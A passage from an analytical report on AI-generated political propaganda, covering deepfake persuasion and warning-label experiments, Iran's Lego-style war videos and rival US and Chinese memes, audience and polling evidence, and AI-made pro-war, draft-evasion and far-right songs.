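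*An Average Joe, a Laptop, and a Dream* (2025) found in an experiment with 443 people that homemade deepfakes created false memories of invented scandals and sometimes reduced voting intentions, but were not consistently more effective than text. According to PsyPost's *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters but may not beat plain text*, 6 percent of people falsely remembered the event after reading about it, compared with 14 percent after an audio or video deepfake and 25 percent after a better deepfake made with a paid service. The effect on political attitudes was modest, and absent for one of the two stories.

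These findings are easier to reconcile if video mainly works as evidence, as Wittenberg and colleagues' results suggest. Footage of a politician taking money seems to prove an accusation, but a video illustrating a foreign policy dilemma adds no evidence to the text.

In *Beyond Credibility* (2025), an experiment with 802 people, a deepfake harmed perceptions of a politician even though participants found it hard to believe. Petrova (2026), in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*, reports the same pattern in a study of more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands. The harm had largely disappeared within a week, but a campaign could release a video in the last days before a vote.

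### Warnings and labels

Clark and Lewandowsky ran three experiments to test whether a warning removes a deepfake's influence. In the first two, a fictional local official called John Carter appeared to admit on hidden camera that he had taken a bribe. In the third, a fictional vegan influencer confessed to eating meat. Some viewers first saw a general warning that deepfakes exist, and others saw a specific warning that this video was one. The table shows the percentage of viewers in the second and third experiments who thought the person was guilty and gave the video as a reason.

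| Video | No warning | General warning | Specific warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bribe, deepfake | 87 | 63 | 47 |
| Bribe, real recording | 90 | 82 | 66 |
| Vegan, deepfake | 88 | Not tested | 56 |
| Vegan, real recording | 83 | Not tested | 79 |

In a comparison group that watched the bribery video with noise drowning out the incriminating words, the figure was 10 percent. The specific warning removed a little over 60 percent of the deepfake's effect on the researchers' seven-point scale of guilt. About half of the viewers in each experiment who accepted that the video was fake still relied on it to judge the person guilty.

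The experiments' fictional setting may partly explain this. John Carter did not exist, so viewers' only information about him came from the video and a short introduction. They may have treated the confession as part of the story, much as someone would call a film character a murderer. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge this possibility, though none of their participants' written explanations mentioned it. People watching a fake of a real politician could weigh it against what they already know, so the warning might work better.

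Spearing and colleagues replicated the result in two experiments with 1,250 British participants each, using a video in which an AI-generated witness accused a fictional politician of a hit-and-run. The warning again reduced the video's influence without removing it. Combining the warning with a voiceover that described the witness as a publicity seeker with fraud convictions cut the video's effect by only about half, compared with an unwarned group who heard that she was a respected doctor. The warning appeared by itself for at least five seconds, so a small label in a busy feed would probably have less effect.

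Warnings can also make people doubt real footage. In Clark and Lewandowsky's second experiment, the general warning made viewers less confident in Carter's guilt when the recording was real. A guilty politician could exploit such doubts by claiming that genuine footage is a deepfake.

Labels on text seem to have less effect. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, showed 1,601 Americans AI-written arguments for policies such as letting colleges pay student-athletes. The arguments moved opinions by almost ten points on average. Telling readers that AI had written them changed this by 0.11 points, with an interval of −1.73 to 1.96, so the label is unlikely to have removed more than about a fifth of the effect. Older people in the study did react more negatively to a message labelled as AI-written than to one labelled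 as human-written.

The different results make sense. Learning that a confession is fake removes the reason to believe it, but an argument for paying student-athletes doesn't get worse when people learn that AI wrote it. Warnings can help with persuasive text if they alert people to an attempt to persuade them. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found this when people read a general warning before talking to a persuasive chatbot. A label naming the sponsor of a song or cartoon might therefore do more than one saying "AI-generated", but the experiments on AI labels did not test this.

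### Clips that nobody takes for real

Much political AI material is not meant to deceive. Wack, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Scrutinizing the Many Faces of Political Deepfakes*, classified 70 deepfakes from the 2024 US election by whether they were realistic and whether they flattered or attacked their subject. Of these, 78 percent were unrealistic, such as those portraying a candidate as a superhero or a film villain, and only 12 percent were realistic attacks. The sample came from a database of known deepfakes, so it may omit realistic ones that nobody detected. Daepp and colleagues found that efforts to counter AI propaganda in Taiwan and India focused on deception, although much of the material had other aims.

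Results from experiments on realistic deepfakes are hard to apply to this material. Most of these experiments measure whether viewers believe that a politician took a bribe or remember a scandal that never happened. A Lego film about an American defeat could make viewers feel contempt for the US president without giving them a false memory, and a researcher who measured only belief would conclude that it had failed. The effect of a warning doesn't transfer either, because the warning told viewers of the John Carter video that it was fake, which viewers of a Lego film already know.

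The finding that deepfakes still cause harm when viewers doubt them is only loosely relevant to cartoon videos. Viewers who doubt a deepfake may still suspect that the accusation has some truth in it, which is different from laughing at a cartoon. In *Responses to Political Deepfakes With Varying Degrees of Deception* (2025), 601 people explained their reactions to three deepfakes. Those who distrusted a plausible one mostly said the politician was insincere. They seem to have judged the clip as they would a real speech, which would not make sense for a video of a Lego figure.

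Lu's *Fighting fake news with fake faces* is the closest experiment to a test of openly comic AI political videos. Lu assigned 1,346 people to watch one of four videos of Donald Trump. Three were deepfakes in which Trump took back false claims about wind energy in a serious, satirical or gently humorous way. The fourth was a real clip about government spending. All three deepfakes reduced belief in the false claims, although nearly 80 percent of participants recognised the video as fake, according to Scherer, in *Funny deepfake videos can reduce misinformation beliefs*. Among Trump's supporters, the gentle humour worked better than the satire. None of the deepfakes changed support for wind energy policies.

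This shows that a video can change factual beliefs without fooling its audience. It's unclear whether the humour or the AI caused the change, because the serious version also worked and no group read the same correction as text. The videos corrected false claims, and people may be more willing to accept true statements than false ones from a fake Trump. The videos had no effect on policy support, which is the more discouraging result for propagandists.

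In Media Diversity Institute's *Slopaganda Turns Stereotypes into Content*, Michał Klincewicz, one of the researchers who coined the term slopaganda, argues that viewers don't believe Iran's Lego-style videos because they are obviously fiction, but that repetition and emotion strengthen associations viewers may not be aware of. This is plausible, and it resembles the older theory that familiarity breeds liking. If he is right, one viewing would do little, so a fair test, as with songs, would have to repeat the clips over several weeks and measure viewers' feelings towards the countries involved as well as their beliefs about the war.

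## Reports on government and party videos: Iran, the United States and China

Testing Klincewicz's idea about repetition would require a controlled audience, which a real campaign doesn't have. Journalists, think tanks and government monitors can still record what a campaign published, who shared it and how often people played it. They have done this in unusual detail for Explosive Media, the Iranian group behind many of the Lego-style war videos.

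### Explosive Media's change of style

The group began with human presenters and a small Farsi-speaking audience. It opened Telegram and Instagram accounts on 25 June 2025 and posted one-minute vertical videos about that month's 12-day war, according to *Explosive Media* (2026), a report by RRM Canada, the Canadian foreign ministry's unit for tracking foreign influence operations.

On 7 March 2026, a week into the next war, the group switched to English and to AI-generated animations with Lego-style figures. Russian and Iranian state media accounts, including RT, shared the first one on X within 12 hours. The group soon opened accounts on TikTok, Rumble, Threads, Bluesky, Spotify and other platforms. It kept making Farsi videos for Telegram, some still with human presenters.

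AI's part in the success that followed is hard to isolate, because the group changed its language, format and intended audience all at once, during a war that dominated American news. Iranian institutions had also been working towards this style for years. Narges Bajoghli, who studies Iranian media at Johns Hopkins University, says in To Vima's *How Iran is gaining ground in the information war* that the Revolutionary Guard, Iran's dominant military force, began investing around a decade ago in companies that could make pro-Iranian material for a younger, more globalised audience. Some older officials resisted this until the war killed much of the old leadership.

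AI probably helped the group most by letting it respond quickly to events. By 10 April it had released more than a dozen videos, according to Ars Technica's *Pro-Iran Explosive Media trolls Trump with AI-generated Lego cartoons* (2026). Minutes after Trump announced that he would not carry out his threat to wipe out "a whole civilization", members were finishing a film in which he plots with Gulf leaders and throws a chair at his generals. A team of fewer than ten people could not have animated the film by hand in a day.

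YouTube closed the group's channel in April. Tabriz reports that YouTube had labelled it a source of violent content, but *YouTube removes pro-Iran channel producing anti-Trump videos* (MacDonald, 2026) reports that a YouTube spokesperson told Middle East Eye the channel had broken the rules on spam, deceptive practices and scams. According to RTÉ, Iran's foreign ministry accused the United States of trying to "suppress the truth". The removal may have added to the videos' appeal. Tabriz writes that the singer of The Strokes told the crowd at the Coachella music festival that the videos had "more facts than local news" and that someone was deleting them. New accounts appeared about as fast as platforms closed the old ones.

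Other people copied the format. NEWSru.co.il's *Автором иранских пропагандистских видео в стиле LEGO оказался медбрат из США* (2026), citing the New York Post, reported in July that a nurse in Milwaukee was making viral Lego-style videos that glorified Iran. It is unclear whether he had any connection with Explosive Media. Opponents of the Iranian government also used the style. In one of their videos, the new supreme leader, Mojtaba Khamenei, and the speaker of parliament enter a tunnel of horrors, and a crowd eventually drags them away.

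On 30 November, the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN published an interview with a member of Explosive Media, and the Persian-language site Gooya News summarised it. He said that the group was independent, although its representative had earlier told the BBC that the Iranian government was a "customer". He also said that the group earned money by selling and licensing its music, and that a member of the US military donated part of his monthly pay, though nobody has confirmed the donation.

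### How joke, song and grievance work together

The Daily Beast's *Iran Trolls Trump’s Epstein Files Woes in Lego Propaganda Video* (2026) calls the group's first Lego film "Narrative of Victory". It is probably the film that Tabriz calls "Narrative of Conquest", since the Persian word *fath* can mean either. Set to orchestral music, it shows Trump, the Israeli prime minister Benjamin Netanyahu and Satan reading a folder marked "Jeffrey Epstein File", a reference to the American financier and sex offender whose files mention Trump. Enraged, Trump punches a red button that launches a missile at an Iranian classroom. The film cuts from the missile to a child's backpack in the rubble. An Iranian soldier cradles the backpack in tears, then fires missiles at Israel. Stockbrokers and Saudi businessmen weep over oil prices, and coffins with American flags come off a plane. At the end, the soldier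 watches an aircraft carrier burn, with the backpack beside him.

The joke about Satan's reading group implies that Trump went to war to hide his ties to Epstein. The film's grievance is real, since a missile hit a school in Minab on the first day of the war and killed more than 150 people, most of them young girls. The evidence points to a stray American Tomahawk. A viewer who knows about Minab may accept the invented motive along with the true event. That would fit transportation theory, in which stories persuade by absorbing their audience, though a two-minute film leaves little time for absorption.

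NUS Middle East Institute's *Iran’s Plastic Propaganda Coup* describes a later clip, with almost no plot, in which a plastic Trump fidgets in a war room while missiles labelled "For Hiroshima" and "For Flight 655" fly towards their targets. Flight 655 was an Iranian airliner that an American warship shot down in 1988, killing all 290 people on board. An AI-generated diss track, a rap that insults a rival, plays over the pictures. The labels present Iran as avenging other people's dead as well as its own, so viewers who resent the United States for any reason can enjoy the clip without liking Iran. Another video applies the same idea to George Floyd, the Black American whom a policeman murdered in 2020, with a lyric about standing up "for everyone your system ever wronged". None of these lists of victims includes the passengers of Flight 752, a Ukrainian airliner that Iranian forces shot down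 in 2020.

According to Bajoghli, the group chose themes that Americans on both the left and the right were already arguing about. Some of these themes are antisemitic. Various pro-Iranian videos show Netanyahu as the puppet master of the United States, and one by Explosive Media shows him drinking blood, which recalls the medieval slander that Jews murdered Christian children for their blood. The group's representative told the BBC that the videos are anti-Zionist, not antisemitic.

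Even an obvious cartoon can spread a false report. One video showed Iranian forces capturing the pilot of a downed American fighter jet, but US special forces had rescued him. The representative suggested to the BBC that there had been no lost pilot and that the Americans had come to steal uranium. An American TikTok influencer told her viewers that the Lego videos had been "shockingly accurate" and had broken the story of the uranium mission. Brandt (2026), in *Iran's Trolling Caught the U.S. Off Guard*, writes that "you can't fact-check a joke". That applies to another of the videos, in which Trump's trousers catch fire as he holds up a sign reading "I am a loser", but less to the video of the pilot, because a journalist can check whether Iran captured him.

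### Counting the audience

RRM Canada's main audience figure, given in its summary, is that at least 83 million users worldwide watched the Lego-style videos in March 2026, but a later passage refers to 83 million total views. The number probably counts views, as the report's graphs do, which would mean that fewer than 83 million people watched. Gooya News repeated the figure as 83 million users.

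RRM Canada also estimates that 200 million users probably saw at least one video that month. Platforms often removed the videos, so a count based on surviving copies is too low. But RRM Canada does not show how it got from 83 million to 200 million, so the larger figure is best read as an informed guess.

Only about 4 million of the 83 million views, or 4.38 percent, came from accounts located in Russia or Iran. RRM Canada concludes that the two countries' state media played a minimal role after the first day. The figure shows that the audience was overwhelmingly foreign, as the group intended. It is weaker evidence about the role of state media, because an RT post can reach American viewers and most Iranians were cut off from the internet at the time. The breakdown by platform also covers only Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, whereas state media promoted the first video early on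 X.

ISD published larger totals for wider sets of accounts. Its *How pro-Iran networks gained a billion views on war propaganda* (2026) counted the views of two coordinated networks with about 20 accounts each. Many of the accounts posed as news outlets, and some of their most popular posts contained fake footage or false rumours that Netanyahu was dead. Sikora and Bodnar's *Iran's diplomats launch a meme war* (2026) studied about 150 accounts of Iranian embassies and officials. ASL19's *Inside the Influence Network of Iran's Diplomatic Missions on X* (2026) counted only embassies and consulates.

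| Source | What it counted | Platform and period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| RRM Canada | Explosive Media's Lego-style videos | Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, March 2026 | 83 million views (also given as users) |
| RRM Canada | People who saw at least one of these videos | March 2026 | 200 million users (estimate) |
| ISD | All posts by two pro-Iranian networks | X, 28 February to 27 March | More than 1 billion views |
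| Sikora and Bodnar | All posts by about 150 official accounts | X, 28 February to 18 April | 896 million views |
| ASL19 | All posts by 98 embassies and consulates | X, 28 February to 10 May | Nearly 600 million views |

Adding these totals would count many people and some accounts more than once, because the embassies appear in two of the rows, embassies shared the networks' posts, and the networks shared Lego-style clips. The totals cannot show which campaign did best, because they cover different periods and numbers of posts. Platforms also count views differently. X counts a view each time a post appears on a logged-in user's screen, even if the user scrolls past it, while TikTok counts one when a video starts playing.

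People often leave out the qualifications when they repeat figures like these. RRM Canada cites ISD for an estimate that Iran's AI-driven operations gained over a billion views in the first month of the war. If this is the count in the table, it includes posts unrelated to AI, such as a list of countries whose ships could pass through the Strait of Hormuz. ISD also found no proof that the Iranian state ran either network.

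Sikora and Bodnar's figures are more useful for comparing the same accounts before and after the war began. In the 50 days before the war, the official accounts published about 10,500 posts and gained 55 million views, about 5,200 per post. In the first 50 days of the war, they published 40,000 posts and averaged about 22,400 views per post. Total views rose sixteenfold because the accounts published roughly four times as many posts, with roughly four times as many views each. Sikora and Bodnar say the war alone cannot explain this rise, which is plausible given how much the style changed. However, they did not compare Iran's embassies with those of another country at war.

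The most viewed embassy post, with 24.1 million views, was an AI video in which Jesus slaps Trump into a pit of fire. It was a response to an image that Trump had posted of himself, apparently as Jesus. Another embassy got 8.8 million views with a German content creator's video of Trump singing "Blockade, blockade" to the tune of the 1980s hit "Voyage, voyage".

### American government memes

US officials had been posting jokes and game references well before the war. In October 2025 the Department of Homeland Security used Master Chief, the hero of the video game *Halo*, in a post that compared immigrants to a horde of mindless monsters, according to 404 Media (2026). *The Disintegration of Free Speech* (2026) cites a Pixar-style AI meme about Somalis that the White House posted in January 2026, after claims of fraud at daycare centres in Minnesota. Trump has shared AI clips of himself as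 a king dumping faeces on protesters from a jet and of Democratic politicians as a mariachi band.

After the strikes on Iran began, the White House posted videos that mixed footage of real missile strikes with clips from *Top Gun*, *Iron Man* and the game *Call of Duty*. Gateway Journalism Review's *War propaganda in the Age of AI* calls them "hype videos". One from early March cut together Superman, Optimus Prime from *Transformers* and Walter White from *Breaking Bad*. Steven Cheung, the White House communications director, posted footage of airstrikes with the cheat code for unlimited ammunition in *Grand Theft Auto: San Andreas*. Cardinal Blase Cupich of Chicago said it was "sickening" to turn the bombing of people into entertainment.

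Most of these war videos combine clips from existing films, games and military footage, which any government could have edited together 20 years ago without an AI generator. Official accounts posted the videos, so it was clear who was behind them.

The American posts had a different audience from the Iranian ones. *AI-savvy pro-Iran groups troll America with Lego Movie-style propaganda videos* (McNeil, 2026) reports that the White House aimed its memes at Americans. Kelsey Atherton of the Center for International Policy, a think tank, compared them in 404 Media to "group-chat in-jokes aimed at keeping cohesion". A viewer who has never played *San Andreas* will not understand the cheat code, but most people recognise a Lego figure. 404 Media treats this as a failure to reach the wider public. Social identity theory suggests it is fairer to judge the memes by whether they kept Trump's supporters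 loyal. About two-thirds of Republicans approved of Trump's handling of the conflict in April, but that figure does not show whether the memes helped.

Audience figures for the American side are unreliable. IBTimes UK's *AI Pro-Trump Propaganda Is Generating Billions of Impressions* (2026) counts impressions, but an impression only means that a post appeared on a screen. Most of the problems with the Iranian figures also apply here.

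### Chinese state media

China's state media have also made AI animations about the Iran war, including a fable about a white eagle and a Persian cat, which evidently stand for the United States and Iran. The audience of such an allegory has to work out who the animals are, much as listeners have to supply a joke's hidden assumption.

China was making such films before today's video generators existed. In 2020 it released *Once Upon a Virus*, a short Lego-style film that mocked the American response to COVID-19. AI makes such films quicker to produce, and Brandt asks whether it could also help Beijing make material that better suits foreign tastes. China seems to have dropped its "wolf warrior" style of diplomacy, in which officials insulted critics online, after it annoyed people abroad. American participants in a study by Incerti and colleagues responded better to pro-China influencers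 than to state media, which suggests that choosing different messengers might help Beijing more than adopting new software.

Chinese outlets also covered the war memes as news. *Behind gunfire and bloodshed* (2026), in the state-run Global Times, reported that the White House's videos had drawn wide criticism for making light of the war's victims, and quoted an American army veteran who had criticised them on US television. CGTN's interview with the Iranian group Explosive Media gave it another international platform. In both cases the Chinese state could criticise Washington through other people's words without writing any jokes itself.

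### Did Iran win?

Many observers thought that Iran had beaten the United States at propaganda. The NUS Middle East Institute article uses the campaign to argue that a weaker state can "win the propaganda war" with cheap tools. Max Lesser of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank highly critical of Tehran, told RFE/RL that the Lego videos were probably among the most successful Iranian propaganda aimed at foreigners he had ever seen. Sikora and Bodnar argue that the diplomats' posts have made people see Iran as a witty underdog and forget or ignore its human rights abuses. They call this rebranding arguably Iran's "most notable win in the war thus far".

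Their evidence for this is engagement. As Brandt points out, reaching people does not necessarily mean persuading them, and a person who likes a joke about Trump may think no better of the government that posted it. A large change in perceptions should show up in opinion polls.

American polls show little sign that the videos changed opinion of the war. The war was unpopular before the first English Lego video appeared. In early February, 21 percent of Americans backed a possible war with Iran, according to Brookings' *Most Americans say the Iran war is bad for America* (2026). University of Maryland's *War with No Rally* (2026) reviewed the earliest polls after the war began, in which about four in ten approved of it. Opinion then barely changed while the videos gathered millions of views. Pew Research Center's *Americans remain critical of Trump administration’s approach to Iran* (2026)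 found that 61 percent disapproved of Trump's handling of the conflict in March and 62 percent in April, and that 59 percent called the use of force the wrong decision in both months. In July, 64 percent said the war had not been worth fighting, according to AP-NORC's *Most say the war with Iran is not worth fighting* (2026).

In mid-March, Raw Story's *Stunning poll reveals what Americans think of Trump's Iran war* (2026) reported a Data for Progress poll which found that most Americans already thought Trump had attacked Iran at least partly to distract from the Epstein scandal. The first Lego film had come out only days before, so the videos did not have to create that suspicion.

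There are more obvious reasons for the war's unpopularity than the memes, such as fuel prices. *Gas Prices Are Americans’ Top Concern in Iran War* (Poushter, Schulman and Prozorovsky, 2026) found that 69 percent of respondents were extremely or very concerned about higher fuel prices. Wars often raise a president's support at first, and the memes may have helped to prevent this. The polls cannot rule this out, because they have no comparison group of Americans who did not see the memes.

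The same survey suggests that Iran's attempt to claim the moral high ground had little success with Americans. Sixty-nine percent, including majorities in both parties, said Iran was not doing enough to avoid civilian casualties, compared with 45 percent who said this of the United States. Not many Americans accepted the message that Iran was winning, either. In YouGov's *Few Americans approve of Trump's handling of Iran*, twice as many thought the United States was winning as thought Iran was.

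One poll does show a drop of roughly 15 percentage points since the war began in the share of Americans who consider Iran an enemy, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation. A separate YouGov survey (2026) put that share at 58 percent at the start of the war. However, the shares for Russia and China fell by about the same amount, and Lego videos about Iran would be unlikely to improve Russia's image as much as Iran's. A general change in how Americans see foreign threats, or in how the pollster asked the question, would explain all three declines.

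Differences between platforms are also hard to interpret. Toufanian and Harty (2026), in *Media Consumption and Views on the Iran War*, found that daily TikTok users largely opposed the war, while daily X users were more likely to support it. Explosive Media got most of its views on TikTok, but TikTok users are younger than average, and younger Americans were more sceptical of the war anyway. Nearly all the embassy jokes in the ISD counts appeared on X, where daily users were more supportive.

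All of these surveys polled Americans, whom Iran had just attacked and whose soldiers it had killed. People in countries outside the war had less reason to resent Iran and may have been easier to win over, so Sikora and Bodnar's claim about Iran's image could be right there even if it is wrong in the United States. Testing this would require surveys from before and after March 2026 in countries such as South Africa, where the Iranian embassy's account grew from about 4,000 followers to more than 150,000 in 50 days.

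## Reports on AI-made political songs

In Explosive Media's films, rap tracks accompany pictures that convey much of the message. Other AI-made political songs circulate on their own, and people may come across them among ordinary music. On 2 October 2026, The New York Times reported that Terrecon, a Ukrainian organisation that analyses threats and supports the country's government, had catalogued 981 AI-generated songs that it considers pro-Russian war propaganda. The songs were available on Spotify, Apple Music, YouTube and Deezer.

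### Terrecon's catalogue

The songs portray Russian soldiers as heroes and Ukrainians as enemies, sometimes with ethnic slurs, according to the Ukrainian news site Glavcom. Their lyrics present the 2022 invasion as a defensive war that Russia was forced to fight. 24 Канал says they describe the front as hell. One of the most popular, a Russian-language rock song made with Suno, praises the Krasnopol guided artillery shell and the Gvozdika howitzer. A user from a settlement near the Siberian city of Tyumen posted it on YouTube with a video montage.

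The genres range from sentimental ballads to thrash metal, and some songs imitate Soviet war songs in a modern style. LaMarre and colleagues' experiment with background music suggests that a song's style can influence listeners by itself, so this variety may matter. With a generator, one person can turn the same idea into a ballad for soldiers' parents and a metal track for teenagers without hiring a musician.

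Most of the songs Terrecon could date came out after 2024, the year Suno and Udio became widespread. Its co-founder Daria Verbytska compares this with Russia's mass use of cheap drones. The comparison is reasonable as a point about cost, but the dates don't show that Russia's overall output of war songs grew, because a catalogue limited to AI songs will contain few from before the generators existed.

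Neither outlet explains how Terrecon searched the streaming services or decided what to include. Each entry depends on two judgements, that AI made the song and that it is propaganda. The second is difficult for a song like "A Soldier's Daughter", about a dead serviceman and the child he leaves behind. Many Russian families have lost someone in the war, and a relative could have written such lyrics out of grief. Terrecon might class a ballad as propaganda when a less involved listener would not. It could test this by having two people classify the songs separately and reporting how often they agreed.

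The listening figures are vague. Glavcom reports that people have played the songs millions of times, and that the artillery song got more than 2 million YouTube views in two years. That one song may account for much of the total. If the 981 songs had 10 million plays altogether, the other 980 would average about 8,200 each, and most would probably have far fewer, since a few hits usually dominate. A Ukrainian AI club track with no political message, "The Mist Dances Across the Earth", did much better. NGL.media's *Write me a hit song* (2025) reports that it was released in May 2025 and had more than 23 million streams on YouTube Music by November.

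The catalogue is good evidence that pro-war AI songs are plentiful and easy to find, and it gives a fair idea of their themes. It is much weaker evidence about their audience. Some of the YouTube viewers may have come for the artillery footage rather than the song, and others may have been Ukrainians checking what Russians listen to. Even Russians who play the song every day may have supported the war before hearing it.

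### Enthusiasts or the state

Nobody has established how directly the Russian government is involved in making or spreading these songs, though it does pay for culture that supports the war. In late September 2026, a representative of the Internet Development Institute, a Moscow organisation under sanctions, said the institute had supported more than 350 artistic projects about the war. This shows that money is available, but not that any of it paid for the songs in the catalogue.

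The user near Tyumen may simply be a private person who likes rock music and artillery. People can also post such songs for royalties or attention. Human musicians were already making pro-war music openly. The Moscow Times' *Dogs of War Go to Heaven* (2025) describes Rap Platoon, a group whose album "Glory to Russia" has 11 tracks glorifying the invasion and the army. The invasion drove many of Russia's most popular artists into exile, which left room for patriotic performers, but experts doubted that these acts would get far.

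Ilya Klishin's *In the Kremlin’s AI Propaganda Blitz, the Noise Is the Signal* (Carnegie Endowment, 2026) argues that Russia's AI campaigns are fragmented, chaotic and often illogical, which helps them pass for genuine public debate. If Klishin is right, the state could be involved in the 981 songs even though there is no obvious plan behind them. But the lack of an obvious plan isn't evidence of state involvement, because hundreds of unconnected enthusiasts would produce the same disorder.

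The songs probably have mixed origins, with the Russian state creating the demand and rewarding some of the supply. After years of encouraging patriotic art, the government does not need to order each song. Nina Khrushcheva, who studies Russian propaganda at the New School in New York, links the songs to the militarisation of Russian politics and culture and sees parallels with the Soviet tradition. She notes that Soviet war songs often reflected the experience of people who had lived through the Second World War, while the AI songs copy only the style.

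### "Mother, I am a draft dodger"

State involvement was disputed more sharply in Ukraine, where songs about avoiding military service spread on TikTok in 2023 and 2024. An official Ukrainian statement blamed Russia for the best known of them, "Mother, I am a draft dodger", according to Olga Zaitseva-Herz on the sound studies blog Sounding Out!

The Center for Countering Disinformation (CCD), part of Ukraine's National Security and Defence Council, said on Telegram that it had detected a growing TikTok campaign that used music videos to disrupt mobilisation and discredit the country's military and political leaders, according to UNN's *Disinformation campaign aimed at disrupting mobilization intensifies on TikTok*. ITV News' *Inside the disinformation battlefield for Ukraine on TikTok* (2024) reports that in September 2024 the CCD called TikTok a more dangerous channel for Russian disinformation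 than Telegram.

The content of the videos and their likely effect are weak evidence about who made them. A song that makes draft evasion seem normal helps Russia no matter who wrote it, and Ukrainians had their own reasons to write one. The government lowered the minimum age for mobilisation from 27 to 25 in April 2024, and videos of recruitment officers seizing men in the street had caused widespread anger. Oleksandr Danylyuk, a former Ukrainian politician and serviceman quoted in RUSI's *Betrayal spreads like wildfire* (2024), called Russia's efforts against conscription partly opportunistic because they exploited strategic mistakes by the Ukrainian government and army.

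Who wrote a song and who promoted it are separate questions. Russian operatives could have commissioned "Mother, I am a draft dodger", or boosted a song that a Ukrainian wrote as a joke. Ukrainians could also have made it popular without Russian help. Evidence that Russian-run accounts shared the song would support only the claim that Russian operatives promoted it. To show who wrote it, investigators would need something like the first upload, the account used to generate it or a record of payment.

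The CCD's record also makes its accusations harder to interpret. It called "Sigma Boy", a 2024 pop hit by two Russian girls, part of Russia's information war. That may be defensible if the term covers any popular Russian export, but then the label is little evidence that anyone in Moscow planned the song. Pro-Russian propagandists can also exploit such warnings. *Fake Ukrainian TV advert urges children to report relatives* (Thomas, 2025) describes an AI-generated video posing as a Ukrainian advertisement that asked young people to turn in family members who listened to Russian music. The video seems to have started on Russian Telegram channels, and people often shared it with captions calling Ukraine a dictatorship.

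How a government should respond depends partly on who made the songs. Asking TikTok to remove them is a reasonable defence if Russia ran the campaign, but if young Ukrainians were singing about their own fears, removal would suppress a domestic argument and perhaps confirm their distrust of the authorities. The effect on other listeners could be the same either way, because someone who sees hundreds of men miming to a song about draft evasion may conclude that evasion is common, as the theory of perceived norms would predict.

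### Borrowed voices

In May 2026, the Russian pop star Shaman (Yaroslav Dronov) used AI to show exiled critics of the government singing in a choir in the video for his song "Mother Russia". They include the journalist and YouTuber Yury Dud, the political scientist Ekaterina Schulmann, the rapper Noize MC and the comedian Maxim Galkin, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Russian pro-war singer releases AI music video showing exiled opposition figures* (2026). Shaman wrote on Telegram that such people speak against Russia for money abroad, but "in my music video they sing for Russia for free".

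Shaman's video is overt propaganda, and knowing who made it is part of the joke. His fans can enjoy the choir because they know that Dud would never join it. The video humiliates the exiles by making them appear to have no control over their own faces, and it probably pleases existing supporters more than it converts anyone. Euronews' *Kremlin-backed artist uses AI deepfakes and stirs controversy* (2026) shows that it also brought him attention abroad. An earlier Russian deepfake, by contrast, could succeed only if soldiers believed it. DFRLab's *AI tools usage for disinformation in the war in Ukraine* (2024) describes how pro-Russian hackers attacked a Ukrainian media outlet on 16 March 2022 and used it to publish a fake video of President Volodymyr Zelensky telling his troops to surrender.

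Ukrainians had used the same method against Ani Lorak, a Ukrainian Eurovision runner-up who continued her career in Russia. Lorak claimed to be politically neutral, but many former fans thought she supported Russia. They made AI songs that imitated her voice, with lyrics she would not have sung. Zaitseva-Herz notes that the parody depends on listeners recognising her voice and emotional style. Some of this material made her appear to support Ukraine, which could have caused her trouble with the Russian authorities. Zaitseva-Herz interprets the songs as revenge and as a public break-up between a singer and her fans.

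A cloned voice can also lend a politician a celebrity's prestige. In 2025, songs appeared online in which AI versions of Beyoncé, Rihanna, Justin Bieber and the imprisoned R. Kelly praised Ibrahim Traoré, the army captain who seized power in Burkina Faso in 2022. Unlike the Lorak parodies, these songs are more persuasive if listeners think they are real, since a real tribute from Beyoncé would show that Traoré had admirers far beyond West Africa. Listeners who know the songs are fake may still enjoy them as fan art. It is unclear who made most of them. They benefit Traoré's government, but also YouTube channel owners who earn advertising money from a popular subject.

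Fertoke, a satirical Russian music project against the war, has become popular on Russian social networks. Its creator writes the verses and uses AI tools to make the songs and videos, which combine figures from history and literature with monuments and quotations from classic films. In an interview with Prokopyeva, *Я и не скрываю, что это пропаганда*, the creator calls the work propaganda and says there is no point in hiding it. Fertoke shows that cheap songs help dissidents as well as governments. A Russian satirist who can't safely hire a band or a studio may gain more from a generator than a ministry that can afford both.

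### Far-right songs and the charts

Extremists quickly began using AI song generators. GNET, a research network that studies extremism and technology, found thousands of posts on one message board about making propaganda music after Suno's release, with thousands more comments and music files. Some threads focused on antisemitic or racist songs, and others on American elections or conspiracy theories. Users urged each other to "weaponize and influence listeners", and one described the plan as making songs, adding videos and uploading them to YouTube.

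The American Anti-Defamation League's *GAI Music Creation Tool Suno Has Been Weaponized to Promote Hate* describes some of the songs made with Suno. One, "Squatting for Hitler", mixes praise of Hitler with misogyny and racism. Another sarcastically urges listeners to join the army for Israel, in line with a conspiracy theory that the United States plans to draft its citizens into a world war on Israel's behalf. These songs seem to be written mainly for people who already share the joke. Jihadist sympathisers have similarly used voice cloning to make cartoon characters sing Islamic State chants.

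Songs with a milder tone have reached much larger audiences. In August 2024 "Verknallt in einen Talahon" ("In love with a Talahon") entered the German singles chart at number 48. "Talahon" is slang for a macho young man, usually from an immigrant family. The song's maker wrote the lyrics and used AI for the music, in the style of an old-fashioned German pop song. He said he was making fun of macho behaviour, while critics thought he was reinforcing prejudice. Such a song suits the AfD's campaign against immigration whether or not anyone commissioned it. Other AI songs openly support the party but are anonymous, so listeners can't tell whether a party worker, a fan or someone looking for advertising income made them.

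In November 2025, a Dutch song whose title means "We say no, no, no to an asylum centre" reached the top of Spotify's Viral 50. The Guardian reported that its maker, who calls himself JW "Broken Veteran", had no musical training and described AI as another tool for expression. He said he objected to government policy, not to refugees. The song then disappeared from Spotify and YouTube. Spotify said the rights holders had removed it, while the maker said he didn't know why it was gone.

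The Viral 50 ranks songs by how fast they are gaining plays and shares, so a song can top it with far fewer listeners than an established hit. The chart position shows that the song spread well beyond a small activist group, but not that it turned people against asylum centres. Asylum had been a major issue in the Dutch general election on 29 October, and some towns had already seen protests against new centres. People who had marched in those protests would be the obvious audience for such a chorus. Opponents who played it out of curiosity or disgust also added to the count.

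### How songs travel

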